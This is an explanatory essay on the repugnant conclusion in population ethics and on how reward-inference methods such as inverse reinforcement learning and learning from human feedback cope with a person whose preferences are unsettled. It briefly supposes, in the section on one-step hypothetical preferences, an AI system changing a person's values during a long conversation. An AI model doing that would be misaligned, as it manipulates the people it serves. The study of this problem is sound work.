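# When people must deliberate to know what they prefer: the repugnant conclusion and reward inference

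## A person who has to think before knowing what they prefer

The repugnant conclusion is a claim in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes. The claim is that for any large and very happy population, there is some much larger one, with lives barely worth living, that would be better. In artificial intelligence, reward inference means using a person's choices, ratings or statements to estimate numerically what that person wants. Its methods usually assume that there is a preference to find. But on a question like the repugnant conclusion, someone may have no settled preference until she has thought for a long time, and the thinking may change what she cares about.

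Suppose a friend asks Ruth to choose between two possible worlds. World A contains 10 billion people, each at welfare 100. World Z contains 2 trillion people, each at welfare 1. Welfare measures how well a life goes for the person living it, and zero marks a life neither worth living nor worth avoiding, so a life in Z is barely worth living. Ruth immediately says A.

Her friend argues that everyone in Z has a little of whatever makes a life good, and that these small amounts add up to 2 trillion units of welfare, against 1 trillion in A, so if more good is better than less, Z is better. Philosophers have stronger arguments, but this one unsettles Ruth. She can't find the false step, and when her friend presses her for an answer, she unhappily says Z. Over the next two weeks she keeps going back to the argument. She wonders why a total that nobody experiences should matter to anyone, and then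 whether she favors A only because she can't picture two trillion of anything. At the end of the two weeks she is less sure than she was on the first afternoon, and she tells her friend that she can't rank the two worlds.

Ruth spent those two weeks deliberating, which means thinking through reasons, cases and arguments before settling on a judgement. Deliberation can happen without learning new facts about the world, and Ruth learned none, because her friend's description had fixed the numbers at the start. A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another, and the word covers rankings that are shown in a choice, stated, or held after thought. For most everyday options these agree closely enough that nobody needs to say which is meant, but for Ruth they differ.

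### What reward inference looks for

A reward function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that are more wanted. For Ruth's two worlds, a function that gives A a 10 and Z a 3 describes somebody who prefers A. *What is ambitious value learning?* discusses a far-reaching proposal to learn from human behaviour an explicit utility function (here, another name for a reward function) that captures what humans care about, and then to build an AI system that maximises it. The reason to learn the function is that people are bad at writing one by hand, where even small errors can lead to bad results, while machine learning is good at using data to pick one hypothesis out of a vast number.

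Most reward inference uses one of two families of methods. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program takes a record of what someone does and searches for a reward function under which those actions make sense. In learning from human feedback, people compare two outputs and mark the better one, a program fits scores that agree with their marks, and developers then train an AI system to produce outputs that score highly. IEAI (2026), a brief from the AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, describes both rankings and trial-and-error learning from feedback as ways that preferences enter model training, and adds that the feedback may come from other AI systems as well as from humans.

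Both families usually look for a single, fixed function. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes the standard set-up of inverse reinforcement learning, in which the person follows one unchanging rule of behaviour based on one reward function. Fitting scores to comparisons commonly involves a similar assumption, since marks that people made at different times are pooled as evidence about one set of scores. Researchers know this is a simplification. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes the preference-based approach as dominant in the theory and practice of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. It lists preference change among the difficulties that the approach's own proponents acknowledge.

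If such a program had a timed record of everything Ruth said, it would show that she answered A on the first afternoon, answered Z an hour later, and gave no ranking after two weeks. She may prefer A and have been confused by a clever argument. She may prefer Z, or she might if she could get past a gut reaction to large numbers. Or she may have had no preference about such worlds before her friend asked, and still be forming one. All three readings fit the record completely, and nothing in it marks any one of her three answers as her preference.

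Collecting more of the same data would not settle which of Ruth's answers the program should serve. After following her for a year, it would have a longer list of answers and dates, and someone would still have to choose among them. Ruth might say that people should trust whatever she thinks after reflection, but that is also a statement made on a particular day, and she could change her mind about it too. Averaging doesn't help either. If the data hold one mark for A over Z and one for Z over A, the fitted scores for the two worlds come out equal, which is how a reward function represents indifference. But Ruth is not indifferent, since she would be appalled to let a coin toss decide between them.

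In the discussion beneath *What is ambitious value learning?*, a commenter objected that someone with different life experiences would become a different person with different values. The post's author replied that anyone who believes this has a very good reason to think the search for the true human utility function is doomed, under any framework in which an AI system maximises such a function. The author also broadly agreed that a person who hears one convincing moral argument and misses another could end up with different goals, even on reflection. Another participant accepted this but hoped that, without outside pressure, he would rarely stop caring about the things that now matter most to him merely because he heard arguments in a different order. They disagree about how much the values of people like Ruth would change, which is partly an empirical question.

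### Slips, temptation and missing facts

People often misreport their preferences or act against them, and reward inference has ways of handling this. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives one of the clearest treatments of such imperfect choosers, and its model shows where Ruth differs from them.

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that infers where an imaginary diner wants to eat from the path she takes through a small grid of streets. In one episode the diner, Alice, takes the shortest route toward a vegetarian café, but passes a donut shop near the café and goes in there instead. A program that assumes people do what they want, apart from random error, has trouble explaining this path because it is a poor way to reach either place. Their program has separate settings for random error and for what the diner believes, such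 as whether a certain noodle shop is open. It also has settings for temptation, which it models as hyperbolic discounting, where the pull of a reward rises steeply as the reward gets close. A person who discounts this way takes 100 dollars today over 110 tomorrow, yet prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30, and changes her mind when the thirtieth day arrives.

With these settings, the program can infer that someone prefers an option she chose less often. The diner ended up at the donut chain on two of three trips and at the café on the other, yet the program put the probability that she prefers the café at 59 percent. When the researchers showed the same trips to 50 people, 54 percent concluded that she prefers the café. That majority is thin, its margin of error extends below half, and the researchers had no standard of correctness other than human opinion. Still, the experiment shows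 that an observer, human or machine, may conclude that someone most wants something other than what she chooses most often.

Every failing in this model leaves the person's utility function unchanged, and none of them describes Ruth. A slip is a random error, and if Ruth had said "A" while meaning "Z", she would have corrected herself as soon as her friend repeated it back. Weakness of will depends on timing, and the diner who gives in to donuts can often say on the way home which choice she stands by. Neither world is closer to Ruth than the other, so neither tempts her, and she does not stand by either answer. Ignorance is a gap in beliefs about the world. If the diner learns that the noodle shop is closed, she takes another street, and everyone, including her, agrees that her informed choice is the better guide to what she wants. Ruth is uncertain about the utility function itself, the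 one component the model treats as fixed, rather than about a fact of that kind.

On the first afternoon Ruth had not noticed where her own principles led, and one could reasonably call that a kind of ignorance. But she learned from her friend's argument only that her liking for A conflicts with her belief that more good is better than less, not which of the two to give up. Unlike learning that a shop is closed, which rules out a plan, learning of this conflict left her at least two ways to resolve it.

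More time to think also tends to work differently on questions of fact. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which volunteers gave probabilities for two sorts of claim: rough numerical estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, and statements by American politicians. On the estimates, they answered within 15 seconds, could revise during the next minute, and then had three minutes more. Their quick answers were often 50 percent and moved towards 0 or 100 as they thought, whereas Ruth began certain and moved towards the middle. Questions like the one about the whale also have correct answers, so the researchers could score both the quick and the slow judgments. The slow ones were more accurate, though by less than the team had expected. The team warned that its dataset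 had serious limitations, so the pattern deserves only modest weight. No one has a correct answer for the choice between A and Z, so a change of mind about it cannot be scored as progress or error.

### How the problem entered work on AI alignment

The diner experiments were part of a larger project. *AI Researcher Owain Evans* (Kumar, 2016) gives the project's title as "Inferring Human Values: Learning 'Ought', not 'Is'" and lists a recommended grant of $227,212 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds research on AI safety. One of the project's stated aims was to address the theoretical question of whether such methods could let an AI system learn the whole of human values. By 2016 Evans and Andreas Stuhlmüller had also begun work on predicting a person's considered judgment from signals that are easier to collect, which led to the study with the whales and the politicians.

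In September 2016, Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the objection more general in a post titled *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*. The title refers to inverse reinforcement learning and its cooperative variant, in which the human and the machine work together. He argued that learning algorithms alone cannot resolve certain well-known ethical puzzles, and one of his cases is very close to Ruth's. A person does not want humanity to become a huge population of barely happy people, but she also has a meta-preference, a preference about what her own preferences should be like, that individual welfare should add up. Depending on how an AI system pointed out the conflict, she could abandon either one. Armstrong asked what her preference is, given only that information.

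Evans came to a similar view about biases. In an interview with Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, he described someone who promises to clean the house, gets a last-minute invitation to a party and can't resist. This could be a bias, or the person could value living for the moment. Evans thought that telling the two apart from behaviour was difficult or even impossible in general, and he counted a precise statement of this difficulty among the project's results. Ruth's case is harder than the one he had in mind, because the party-goer at least has a view about parties, while Ruth has no view about the question she faces.

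Later proposals use different moments in a record like Ruth's. Evans and colleagues wanted to predict the slow judgment, arguing that a careful evaluation is more useful to a student choosing a video lecture than the number of clicks. *One-step hypothetical preferences*, a later post in Armstrong's line of work, uses the first reaction instead. An AI system briefly describes a new case to a person and records a reaction as close as possible to their immediate one; the post suggests the repugnant conclusion as one such case. The exchange is brief because a longer conversation would give the system more power to change the person's values when it should only report them. For Ruth, Armstrong's procedure returns A, while the slow judgment returns no ranking.

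There are reasons for both choices, but neither follows from the data. *Deliberation as a method to find the actual preferences of humans*, a survey of ways to use reflection for this purpose, leaves "actual preferences" undefined, on the grounds that we understand the foundations of ethics too poorly to tell what the term should mean or whether such preferences exist. In Armstrong's research programme, people therefore have to supply the right assumptions about what counts as a preference and how to combine several into one function, while the AI system does most of the inferring, as the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it.

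### Why it matters if nobody will choose between A and Z

Ruth will never have to choose between the two worlds, but smaller choices of the same kind do come up. A government that pays families to have more children, knowing that housing and schools will not keep pace, accepts a somewhat larger population with somewhat lower welfare. A country that uses up its farmland or water quickly may be making the reverse trade over a century or two. Officials mostly settle such matters on other grounds, such as pensions or the freedom of parents, and they are probably right to. But when a forecast covers many generations, someone has to choose a value for additional lives, and that value can outweigh everything else in the calculation.

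Powerful AI systems would make the choice harder to avoid. Suppose someone instructs such a system to make the long-term future go as well as possible. The system then needs some rate of exchange between the number of lives and their quality. It would steer away from anything like Z if it took the rate from Ruth on the first afternoon, but towards Z if it took the rate an hour later. A system built to maximise the function it has learned would also push much further in either direction than Ruth intended.

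One response is to postpone the question. *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* describes a scenario in which humanity halts technological progress after building AI but before settling space, and people spend thousands or even millions of years on philosophy, perhaps with AI help. In another, AI systems remain corrigible, meaning they accept correction from their users. Some of those users care about getting the philosophy right, and their systems keep them safe, with a fair share of the universe's resources, until they have done so. Both scenarios depend on long deliberation ending in an answer that people would be right to act on. Ruth moved away from such an answer after two weeks of deliberation. This is weak evidence about what a thousand years would do, but no one has observed deliberation that long.

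## The repugnant conclusion and why it is hard to accept or reject

Ruth's friend argued for Z by adding up welfare and assuming that the larger sum is better. That assumption is the total view. Anyone who dislikes Z can reject that view, but the philosopher Derek Parfit, who named the repugnant conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), found that other arguments lead to the same conclusion from assumptions that look much safer.

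The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006) quotes Parfit's statement, which compares a population of at least ten billion very happy people with a much larger one whose members have lives barely worth living. It calls the larger population better only "if other things are equal". Petersen explains in *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion* that Parfit pictured such lives in two ways. They could be evenly drab, with potatoes to eat and muzak to listen to, or they could swing between ecstasy and agony, with the ecstasy just outweighing the agony.

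The clause about other things being equal sets aside freedom, justice, knowledge and anything else that might affect the comparison. The puzzle therefore arises not only for utilitarianism, which judges acts by the welfare they produce, but also, as *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* points out, for every moral theory on which welfare matters at least when all else is equal.

### Two steps from A to Z

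*In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer, 2008) gives a version of Parfit's argument that needs only one world in between. Huemer accepts the repugnant conclusion. He uses "better" to mean better overall, not better for a particular person or group. His example starts with a million people, but the argument works just as well with Ruth's two worlds.

The world in between, A+, contains the 10 billion people of A, at welfare 101 instead of 100, and another 1.99 trillion people at welfare 0.1. Z contains the same 2 trillion people as A+, all at welfare 1.

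| World | Who lives there | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 1 trillion | 100 |
| A+ | 10 billion at 101 and 1.99 trillion at 0.1 | 1.209 trillion | about 0.6 |
| Z | 2 trillion at 1 | 2 trillion | 1 |

Huemer's first premise, which he calls benign addition, is that a world gets better if everyone in it becomes better off and new people with worthwhile lives join them. This makes A+ better than A. His second premise is that if two worlds contain the same people, the one with higher total wellbeing, higher average wellbeing and a more equal distribution is better. Moving from A+ to Z, 10 billion people lose 100 units each, a total of 1 trillion, while 1.99 trillion people gain 0.9 each, a total of 1.791 trillion. Everyone ends up equal, so Z is better than A+. The third premise is that "better than" is transitive, so because Z is better than A+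 and A+ is better than A, Z is better than A.

Huemer notes that he can build a suitable A+ whenever Z's total wellbeing exceeds A's by even a little. Someone who accepts these premises has therefore accepted nearly everything a defender of the total view wants, even though the total view does not appear in any of them.

### Whether extra people can spoil a world

Most opponents attack the first premise. Huemer defends it by asking what each person would choose out of self-interest. The original 10 billion would choose A+ because they gain a point, and the added people would choose it because they would rather live at 0.1 than not live at all. If everyone concerned would welcome the change, it is hard to see how it could make things worse.

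Many people nevertheless think something is badly wrong with A+. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, quotes a referee's report in which Parfit observed that most people easily believe A+ is worse than A if the extra lives are only just worth living. In the version Parfit was discussing, the original people gain nothing, but raising their welfare from 100 to 101 seems unlikely to change many minds. Huemer's defence will not persuade someone who thinks the presence of the extra people makes the world worse, however glad those people are to be there.

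The simplest theory that supports this reaction is the average view, on which the population with the higher average welfare is better. It ranks A far above both A+ and Z, so the argument fails at its first step. But suppose someone can add to world A either 10 billion people at 50, who have good lives, or 1 billion people at −100, who live in torment. Adding the good lives would lower the average to 75, while adding the tormented ones would lower it only to about 82, so on the average view it is better to add the tormented people. Arrhenius calls this kind of result the sadistic conclusion. Parfit also objected, and Huemer repeats, that on the average view, whether a couple should have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were.

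Variable-value theories are meant to keep the attractive parts of both views by letting each extra life count for less as the population grows. In the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's version, the value of a population is its average welfare times a multiplier that rises with population size but never passes a ceiling. Arrhenius tests it on a single person at welfare 100, with multipliers of 1, 1.9 and 2.71 for one, two and three people. If two people at +1 join her, the average is 34 and the value is about 92. If one person at −1 joins her instead, the average is 49.5 and the value is about 94, so adding the unhappy person comes out better. A cleverer formula probably won't help much, because *Revisiting variable-value population principles* proves that, under a fairly mild condition, every theory in a broad class of this kind that avoids the repugnant conclusion implies the sadistic one.

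A critical-level theory still adds up contributions from each life, but each life contributes its welfare minus a fixed positive amount, the critical level. If the level is 5, each person in A contributes 95 and the world is worth 950 billion. Each person in Z contributes −4, so Z is worth −8 trillion. But a world of 10 billion people at −100, each contributing −105, is worth −1.05 trillion. It therefore counts as far better than Z under the theory, even though everyone in Z has a life worth living. The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson, the best-known defenders of this approach, accept such results, according to Huemer.

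Greaves shows in *Population axiology* that lowering the critical level does not save the theory. If the level is 5, a trillion people at welfare 6 count as better than A, which is the repugnant conclusion with slightly better lives. A higher level makes that version easier to accept, because the lives just above that level are decent, but it also counts more lives that people are glad to have as making the outcome worse.

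### Rankings that depend on who exists, or run in a circle

Another family of views starts from the idea that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. Jan Narveson, an early defender of the idea, wrote that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Such a view still accepts the argument's first premise, where the extra people are added, because A+ is better for the 10 billion people who exist either way. Z is also better than A+, if large gains to many can outweigh losses to a few. But A is better than Z when we compare them directly, so the ranking is circular. The original people would fall from 100 to 1, and the others, who have no welfare in A, do not count as gaining anything.

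Huemer's main objection is that Narveson's principle would count it as an improvement to create ten billion people who would spend their lives in agony, if doing so made everyone already alive slightly better off. The change harms nobody who would otherwise have existed. Greaves adds a problem for anyone who reads "neutral" as "equally good". Adding a person at welfare level 5 would then be as good as adding nobody, and so would adding the same person at level 100. The two additions would therefore be equally good, though the second is plainly better. Ruth's friend also never told her whether anyone lived in both A and Z. If nobody did, Narveson's principle gives no reason to favour A.

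One theory derived from this view avoids the circle by making the ranking depend on which options are available. Greaves describes theories that minimise harm, where a person's harm is the amount by which her welfare falls short of the most she could have had. If A and A+ are the only options, A+ involves no harm and is better. If Z is also available, the 1.99 trillion extra people in A+ each fall 0.9 short, for a total of 1.791 trillion, and the original people in Z each fall 100 short, for a total of 1 trillion. In A, the original people each fall only 1 short, for a total of 10 billion, so A is best. This closely matches what many people want to say about the three worlds. The drawback is that adding Z to the options reverses the ranking of A and A+. In its simplest form, the theory also ranks two worlds as equally good whenever no one exists in both.

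Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels go further and deny that "better than" is transitive. Rachels starts from fifty years of ecstasy. A slightly milder pleasure that lasts much longer would be better, and a still milder and longer one would be better again, but he thinks no amount of the very mild pleasure at the end of the series is as good as the original ecstasy. Huemer replies that people's intuitions shift when the ecstasy lasts only one second, which suggests to him that they fail to grasp the long durations.

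The usual case against circular rankings is the money pump. A person who prefers A+ to A, Z to A+ and A to Z would pay a little for each swap, and after three payments she would be back where she started with less money. Huemer also gives an argument that involves no trading. Suppose P, Q, R and S are unrelated things, with P better than Q, Q better than R, R better than S, and S better than P. Having P and R together must be better than having Q and S, since P beats Q and R beats S. But Q beats R and S beats P, so having Q and S must also be better than having P and R. Avoiding this contradiction requires denying that combining unrelated better things gives a better combination, which few people will want to do.

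### Losing the best things in life

Fewer people reject the second premise, because hardly anyone thinks that equality is bad. But in the step from A+ to Z, ten billion people lose nearly everything that made their lives excellent, while the others, whose lives were barely worth living, become only slightly better off.

Parfit tried to build a theory called perfectionism on this loss. It holds that losing one of the best things in life makes an outcome worse even if the people affected gain a great deal on balance. In his example, Mozart's music disappears first on the way from A to Z, then Haydn's, and at the end only muzak is left. Huemer objects that a perfectionist might have to let a few people hear Mozart rather than give millions food and medical care. Parfit sometimes found the view crazy, and he conceded that Haydn is only slightly worse than Mozart, which makes it hard to say why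 no amount of Haydn could make up for the loss of Mozart.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof by Arrhenius that raises the same difficulty without relying on music. It concerns kinds of day ranked from wonderful to dreary, where neighbouring kinds differ by as little as a pinprick. If some number of wonderful days is better than any number of dreary ones, then the series must contain two almost identical kinds of day where some number of the better kind is better than any number of the worse. Few people can believe that a pinprick makes so much difference. But many of them also feel sure that no quantity of muzak and potatoes adds up to a wonderful life, and the proof does not weaken that feeling.

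### Parfit's appeal to imprecision

Greaves lists a 2016 paper by Parfit among several attempts to escape the repugnant conclusion by treating the ranking of populations as vague or incomplete. On this view, two very different worlds may be only imprecisely comparable, so that neither is better and they are not exactly equal.

Imprecision helps most against Parfit's original argument, which runs through a long series of worlds. Each round adds some people and then evens out welfare, and Parfit claims only that the addition leaves things "not worse". In an imprecise ranking, "not worse" is not transitive, so each world in the series could be not worse than the one before it even if the last is worse than the first.

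The appeal to imprecise comparability achieves less against an argument that takes a single large step. Suppose that A and A+ are imprecisely comparable and that Z is better than A+. Then Z need not be better than A, so the repugnant conclusion does not follow. But A cannot be better than Z either, because A would then be better than A+, contradicting the first assumption. Someone who shares Ruth's first reaction, that A is plainly the better world, can therefore avoid the repugnant conclusion but has to give up that judgment.

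Huemer designed his version with this reply in mind. He raises the original people to 101, which makes A+ better than A and not merely "not worse". A defender of imprecision has to answer that A and A+ are so different that one extra point each does not settle which is better. This is reasonable for very different worlds in general, but Arrhenius asks what makes these two so different. If only welfare counts, and we can compare one person's welfare with another's, he sees no clear reason why a very happy population and a drab one should be hard to compare, though he allows that someone might find one.

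### Arrhenius's theorem

One might still hope that a better theory is waiting for someone to think of it. Arrhenius proved in 2000 that, within certain limits, there is none. He considered every possible way of ranking populations by welfare alone, on the assumption that any two populations can be ranked, and showed that none of them meets all of the following conditions:

- If two populations are the same size and everyone in one is better off than everyone in the other, the one with the better-off people is better.
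- If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than everyone already there, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are worse off still.
- There is some number of very happy people whose addition, together with one slightly unhappy person, is at least as good as adding equally many people whose lives are barely worth living.
- A perfectly equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with less total welfare.
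- Adding people with lives worse than nothing is never better than adding people with lives worth living.
- Some very happy population is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living, so the repugnant conclusion is false.

The proof compares two worlds of the same size. In the first, some people are very happy and many others are at welfare 3, while in the second everyone is at welfare 2. The first world must be better because everyone in it is better off. Arrhenius then shows that the remaining conditions imply that the second world is at least as good.

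Since that world is perfectly equal, it is at least as good as an unequal world with a lower average, containing the happy population, a second very happy group and an enormous crowd at 1. Replacing the crowd with one slightly unhappy person cannot improve the unequal world, because it would be sadistic to prefer adding the unhappy person. If the numbers are chosen suitably, then replacing the second happy group and the unhappy person with a modest group at 4 is not an improvement either, because one slightly unhappy life does not outweigh so much happiness.

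The last step is to compare adding the modest group at 4 with adding the crowd at 3. If the repugnant conclusion is false, we can choose a happy population that is at least as good as any drab world. This includes an equal world at 4, which is itself at least as good as the happy population with the crowd, so adding the crowd is no improvement. If adding the modest group were worse than adding the crowd, it would be bad, and adding the crowd, which is larger and worse off, would have to be at least as bad, which is a contradiction. So adding the modest group is at least as good as adding the crowd. The world at 2 is therefore at least as good as the mixed world, even though everyone in the mixed world is better off.

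The conditions of Arrhenius's 2000 theorem do not include benign addition, or the simpler principle that adding worthwhile lives never makes a world worse, which many opponents of the repugnant conclusion were ready to drop. His *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011) gives a further theorem whose conditions he considers weaker and more compelling. The 2000 theorem does assume that any two populations can be ranked, and he acknowledges that it fails without this assumption. Imprecision is therefore the most promising way to avoid the theorem's conclusion, but it leaves some pairs of worlds unranked.

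### Reasons to accept the conclusion

Huemer accepts the repugnant conclusion. He thinks that if several firm, widely shared principles conflict with one bare intuition, and we can explain how that intuition might arise from a mistake, we should give up the intuition.

His best-known explanation is that we are bad at imagining large numbers. When we try to imagine a billion years, he writes, our state of mind is hardly different from when we imagine a million. So once an imagined population passes a fairly low level, adding people does little to our feelings about it, whereas changing their average welfare does a lot. Since the case for Z rests entirely on the size of its population, we would intuitively judge Z to be worse whether or not numbers matter morally.

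People also do badly at adding up small amounts. Huemer's example is a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick, folded in half fifty times. Most people guess that the result would be less than a hundred feet thick, but it would be about 18 million miles thick. He also suspects that we may be asking ourselves which world we would rather live in, which ignores the number of people, or that we may try to picture a life at welfare 1 and accidentally imagine one at −1.

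A defender of A can test the large-numbers explanation by making the worlds smaller. One could contain 100 people at welfare 100 and the other 20,000 people at welfare 1. The ratios are the same as between A and Z, but 20,000 people would fit in a sports arena. Someone who still strongly favours the world of 100 people probably doesn't favour it only because she can't picture trillions. Huemer could answer that our feelings stop responding to differences in number long before 20,000, and he may be right.

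More seriously, his explanation removes a reason for thinking A better but gives none for thinking Z better, and he says himself that it does not settle whether numbers matter. Any reason for thinking Z better has to come from the premises, and some of their appeal also depends on cases too big to imagine. Ruth can't picture 1.99 trillion people gaining 0.9 each any more clearly than she can picture Z.

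Huemer gives another case without large numbers. Jon and Mary have two children and are considering a third, who would have a good life but make the parents slightly worse off. A friend advises that it would be better not to have the child. They do anyway, and twenty years later the friend remarks at dinner, in front of the daughter, that it would have been better if she had never been born. Most people find the advice reasonable and the remark outrageous, though both express the same judgement. Huemer concludes that we are biased against people who do not exist yet. But part of the outrage may be at the friend's rudeness, and it is not obvious which of the two reactions we should revise.

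The utilitarian Torbjörn Tännsjö defends the conclusion by arguing that lives barely worth living are not very different from the lives of affluent people in rich countries. If so, people in Z live much as his readers do, rather than in misery, and we have no good idea of what life in A would be like.

Petersen cites Nils Holtug's reply that his own life could be significantly worse and still be worth living, which could not be true if his life were barely worth living now. Tännsjö answers by citing people disabled in accidents who say they came to find their lives as good as before. Petersen points out that not everyone recovers in this way. He taught philosophy to people with mental illnesses who told him that their lives were much worse than before they fell ill, but still worth living.

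In one reply, Arrhenius grants Tännsjö's claim about our lives and supposes that everyone now alive is at the level of Z. We could fill the future with many more people like us, or keep the population as it is and make everyone extremely happy. Arrhenius finds it obvious that we should make people happier. Petersen, who rejects Tännsjö's arguments, does not find this obvious. He compares it to a choice between giving his father fifty more years of drug-induced bliss and having a child with an ordinary good life. The two philosophers share most of their premises and considered nearly the same case, but reacted differently.

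### The 2021 joint statement

In 2021 Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, a group of 29 philosophers, economists and others, published a joint statement titled *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* They agreed that a theory can be minimally adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion. They also agreed that the fact that many plausible theories imply it is no reason to doubt ethics as such, and that other features of a theory matter and may be decisive. They did not endorse the conclusion or the total view.

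The signatories agree on this for different reasons. Some distrust the intuition, for example because large numbers are hard to grasp. The statement cites Huemer, the philosopher John Broome and a chapter by Johan Gustafsson, one of the signatories, on this difficulty. Others doubt that "a life worth living" has a clear enough meaning for the question to make sense, or think that the rival theories will have the same implications for every choice people actually face.

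In *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, two of the signatories, Budolfson and Spears (2022), make the more surprising argument that theories famous for avoiding the conclusion also imply it when we compare additions to an existing population instead of whole worlds. Suppose that 100 billion people have already lived at −20. If we add the people of A, the average over everyone who ever lives rises to about −9. If we add the people of Z, it rises to exactly 0, so on the average view, it is better to add Z. Budolfson and Spears prove a general result of this sort for total, average, critical-level and variable-value theories, and infer that avoiding the conclusion can't be a fair test of any of them. The result is sound, but it depends on a broader definition of the repugnant conclusion than Parfit's. Someone who objects to Z as a whole world may think that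 adding its people after a miserable past is a different question.

*Avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion is not necessary for population ethics* (2021) drew criticism more for its form than its content. In the discussion beneath a forum post announcing the statement, one commenter agreed with every claim but thought publishing it was inappropriate, because philosophers should persuade by argument and not by collecting signatures. Another found it somewhat like an appeal to authority. Dean Spears replied that the statement takes a substantive position and that such collaborations are normal in a field that includes economists. Other participants argued that population ethics had grown up around Parfit's wish to avoid the conclusion, so someone needed to question that assumption openly. The critics have a point, since most of the statement's arguments had appeared elsewhere, but it did show that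 a sizeable group of specialists with no shared theory no longer treat the intuition against Z as fixed.

Parfit had moved some way in the same direction. In a 2017 paper quoted by Zuber and colleagues, he called part of his earlier reasoning a "mistake", because we cannot justifiably reject strong arguments just by calling their conclusions implausible. This concession is about method and does not commit him to thinking that Z is better.

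### Agreeing with every step

Committed defenders of the total view and the average view disagree about Z, but each has a consistent position and could tell an observer what it is. Ruth's difficulty is different. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, write that the impossibility theorems appear to show that our considered moral beliefs contradict one another, so at least one of them must be false. The theorems don't identify which one. Greaves thinks that choosing a theory seems to come down to "which intuition one is least unwilling to give up", and a person can be about equally unwilling to give up several.

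Suppose the friend returns and asks Ruth about A+. She picks A+ over A because everyone who was there before is better off and the newcomers are glad to be alive. She picks Z over A+ because it would seem callous to keep nearly two trillion people at a tenth of a unit for the sake of a privileged few. When the friend asks about A and Z again, she picks A. She gives all three answers sincerely within five minutes, but no consistent ranking of the three worlds fits them all.

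## Four ways of not knowing what one prefers

Ruth's answers could have any of four causes, which call for different remedies. She may lack facts about the lives in the two worlds. She may not have worked out what her own commitments imply. She may hold a principle that contradicts her judgement about a case. Or there may be no preference between A and Z for her to know. She could honestly say "I don't know which I prefer" in any of these cases, and more than one may apply at once.

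### Missing facts

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, put off trying durian until he had published *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book on keeping AI systems under human control. One writer he quotes thought the fruit had the best flavour of any, and another compared it to sewage and used surgical swabs. Russell wanted to be able to write, "I simply don't know which camp I will be in." He calls this epistemic uncertainty and says that he can't resolve it by thinking, though he could by eating some durian or by comparing his DNA with that of people who love or hate it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Human Compatible* (2019), an interview about the book, he gives this as one reason nobody can build a machine with the right objective already in it.

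Ruth lacks facts of this kind about Z. Her friend told her that everyone there has welfare 1, but she does not know whether such a life is dull, swings between joy and misery, or is much like her own, as Tännsjö thinks. If she could live one for a month, she might find it pleasant and mind Z less, but she would have learned about only one life out of 2 trillion. Parfit (2016) mentions the claim that Z seems repugnant because of what we cannot adequately imagine. If that is right, Ruth also lacks an experience that no human being could have.

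When a person doesn't know what she prefers only because she lacks facts, the question has an answer, and someone else may know it before she does. Russell imagines a robot that detects its owner's strong genetic predisposition to despise durian, and so knows her preference before she does. He thinks the same holds for larger choices. If you could watch two films of your possible future lives, he writes, you would usually come to prefer one, and which one depends on who you are now. This is plausible for fruit and fairly plausible for careers, but less so for the choice between populations A and Z, because Ruth would not appear in a film of either.

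In an endnote, Russell also mentions a person whose preferences "have not yet been formed" as a case for later work. His paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists people who do not know their own preferences among the cases researchers have already added to his basic model, but it counts changeable preferences among the open problems.

### Unfinished reasoning

Russell contrasts durian with the board game Go. He can see every stone in two Go positions and knows he wants to win, but he can't say which position he prefers because he can't work out all the consequences of either. Calculation would help here, whereas tasting something would not. When the champion Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo, he played at least one move that guaranteed his defeat, and Russell points out that we would be wrong to infer that Lee wanted to lose.

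Real choices often mix the two. In Russell's example, a careers counsellor offers Alice, a school-leaver, a choice between librarian and coal miner. She doesn't know whether she would mind coal dust more than book dust, as in the durian case. She also can't work out how she would make the best of each career, as in the Go case. Finally, she has an ordinary doubt about the world, because the local mine may close.

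Before her friend brought up A+, Ruth was partly in the Go player's position. She accepted benign addition, the principle about equality and higher totals, and the transitivity of "better than", but had never put them together. Suppose Tom accepts the same three principles and has no feelings about A. For him, Huemer's argument is like a long calculation. He follows it to the end, finds that he prefers Z, and says he was unsure before only because he hadn't worked it out.

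Someone else could have worked it out for him. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a similar case, a game in which a person accepts a robot's help because she cannot identify on her own the actions that would improve on her present situation.

Some formal work treats all uncertainty about one's own values in this way. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) assumes that a person could, in principle, specify her preferences given enough time. With almost no time, she is unsure which specification is right, and the paper represents this uncertainty as a probability distribution over reward functions. On the first afternoon, Ruth might have given 70 percent probability to functions that rank A above Z and 30 percent to those that rank Z above A. With enough thought, she should come to put all the probability on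 one function.

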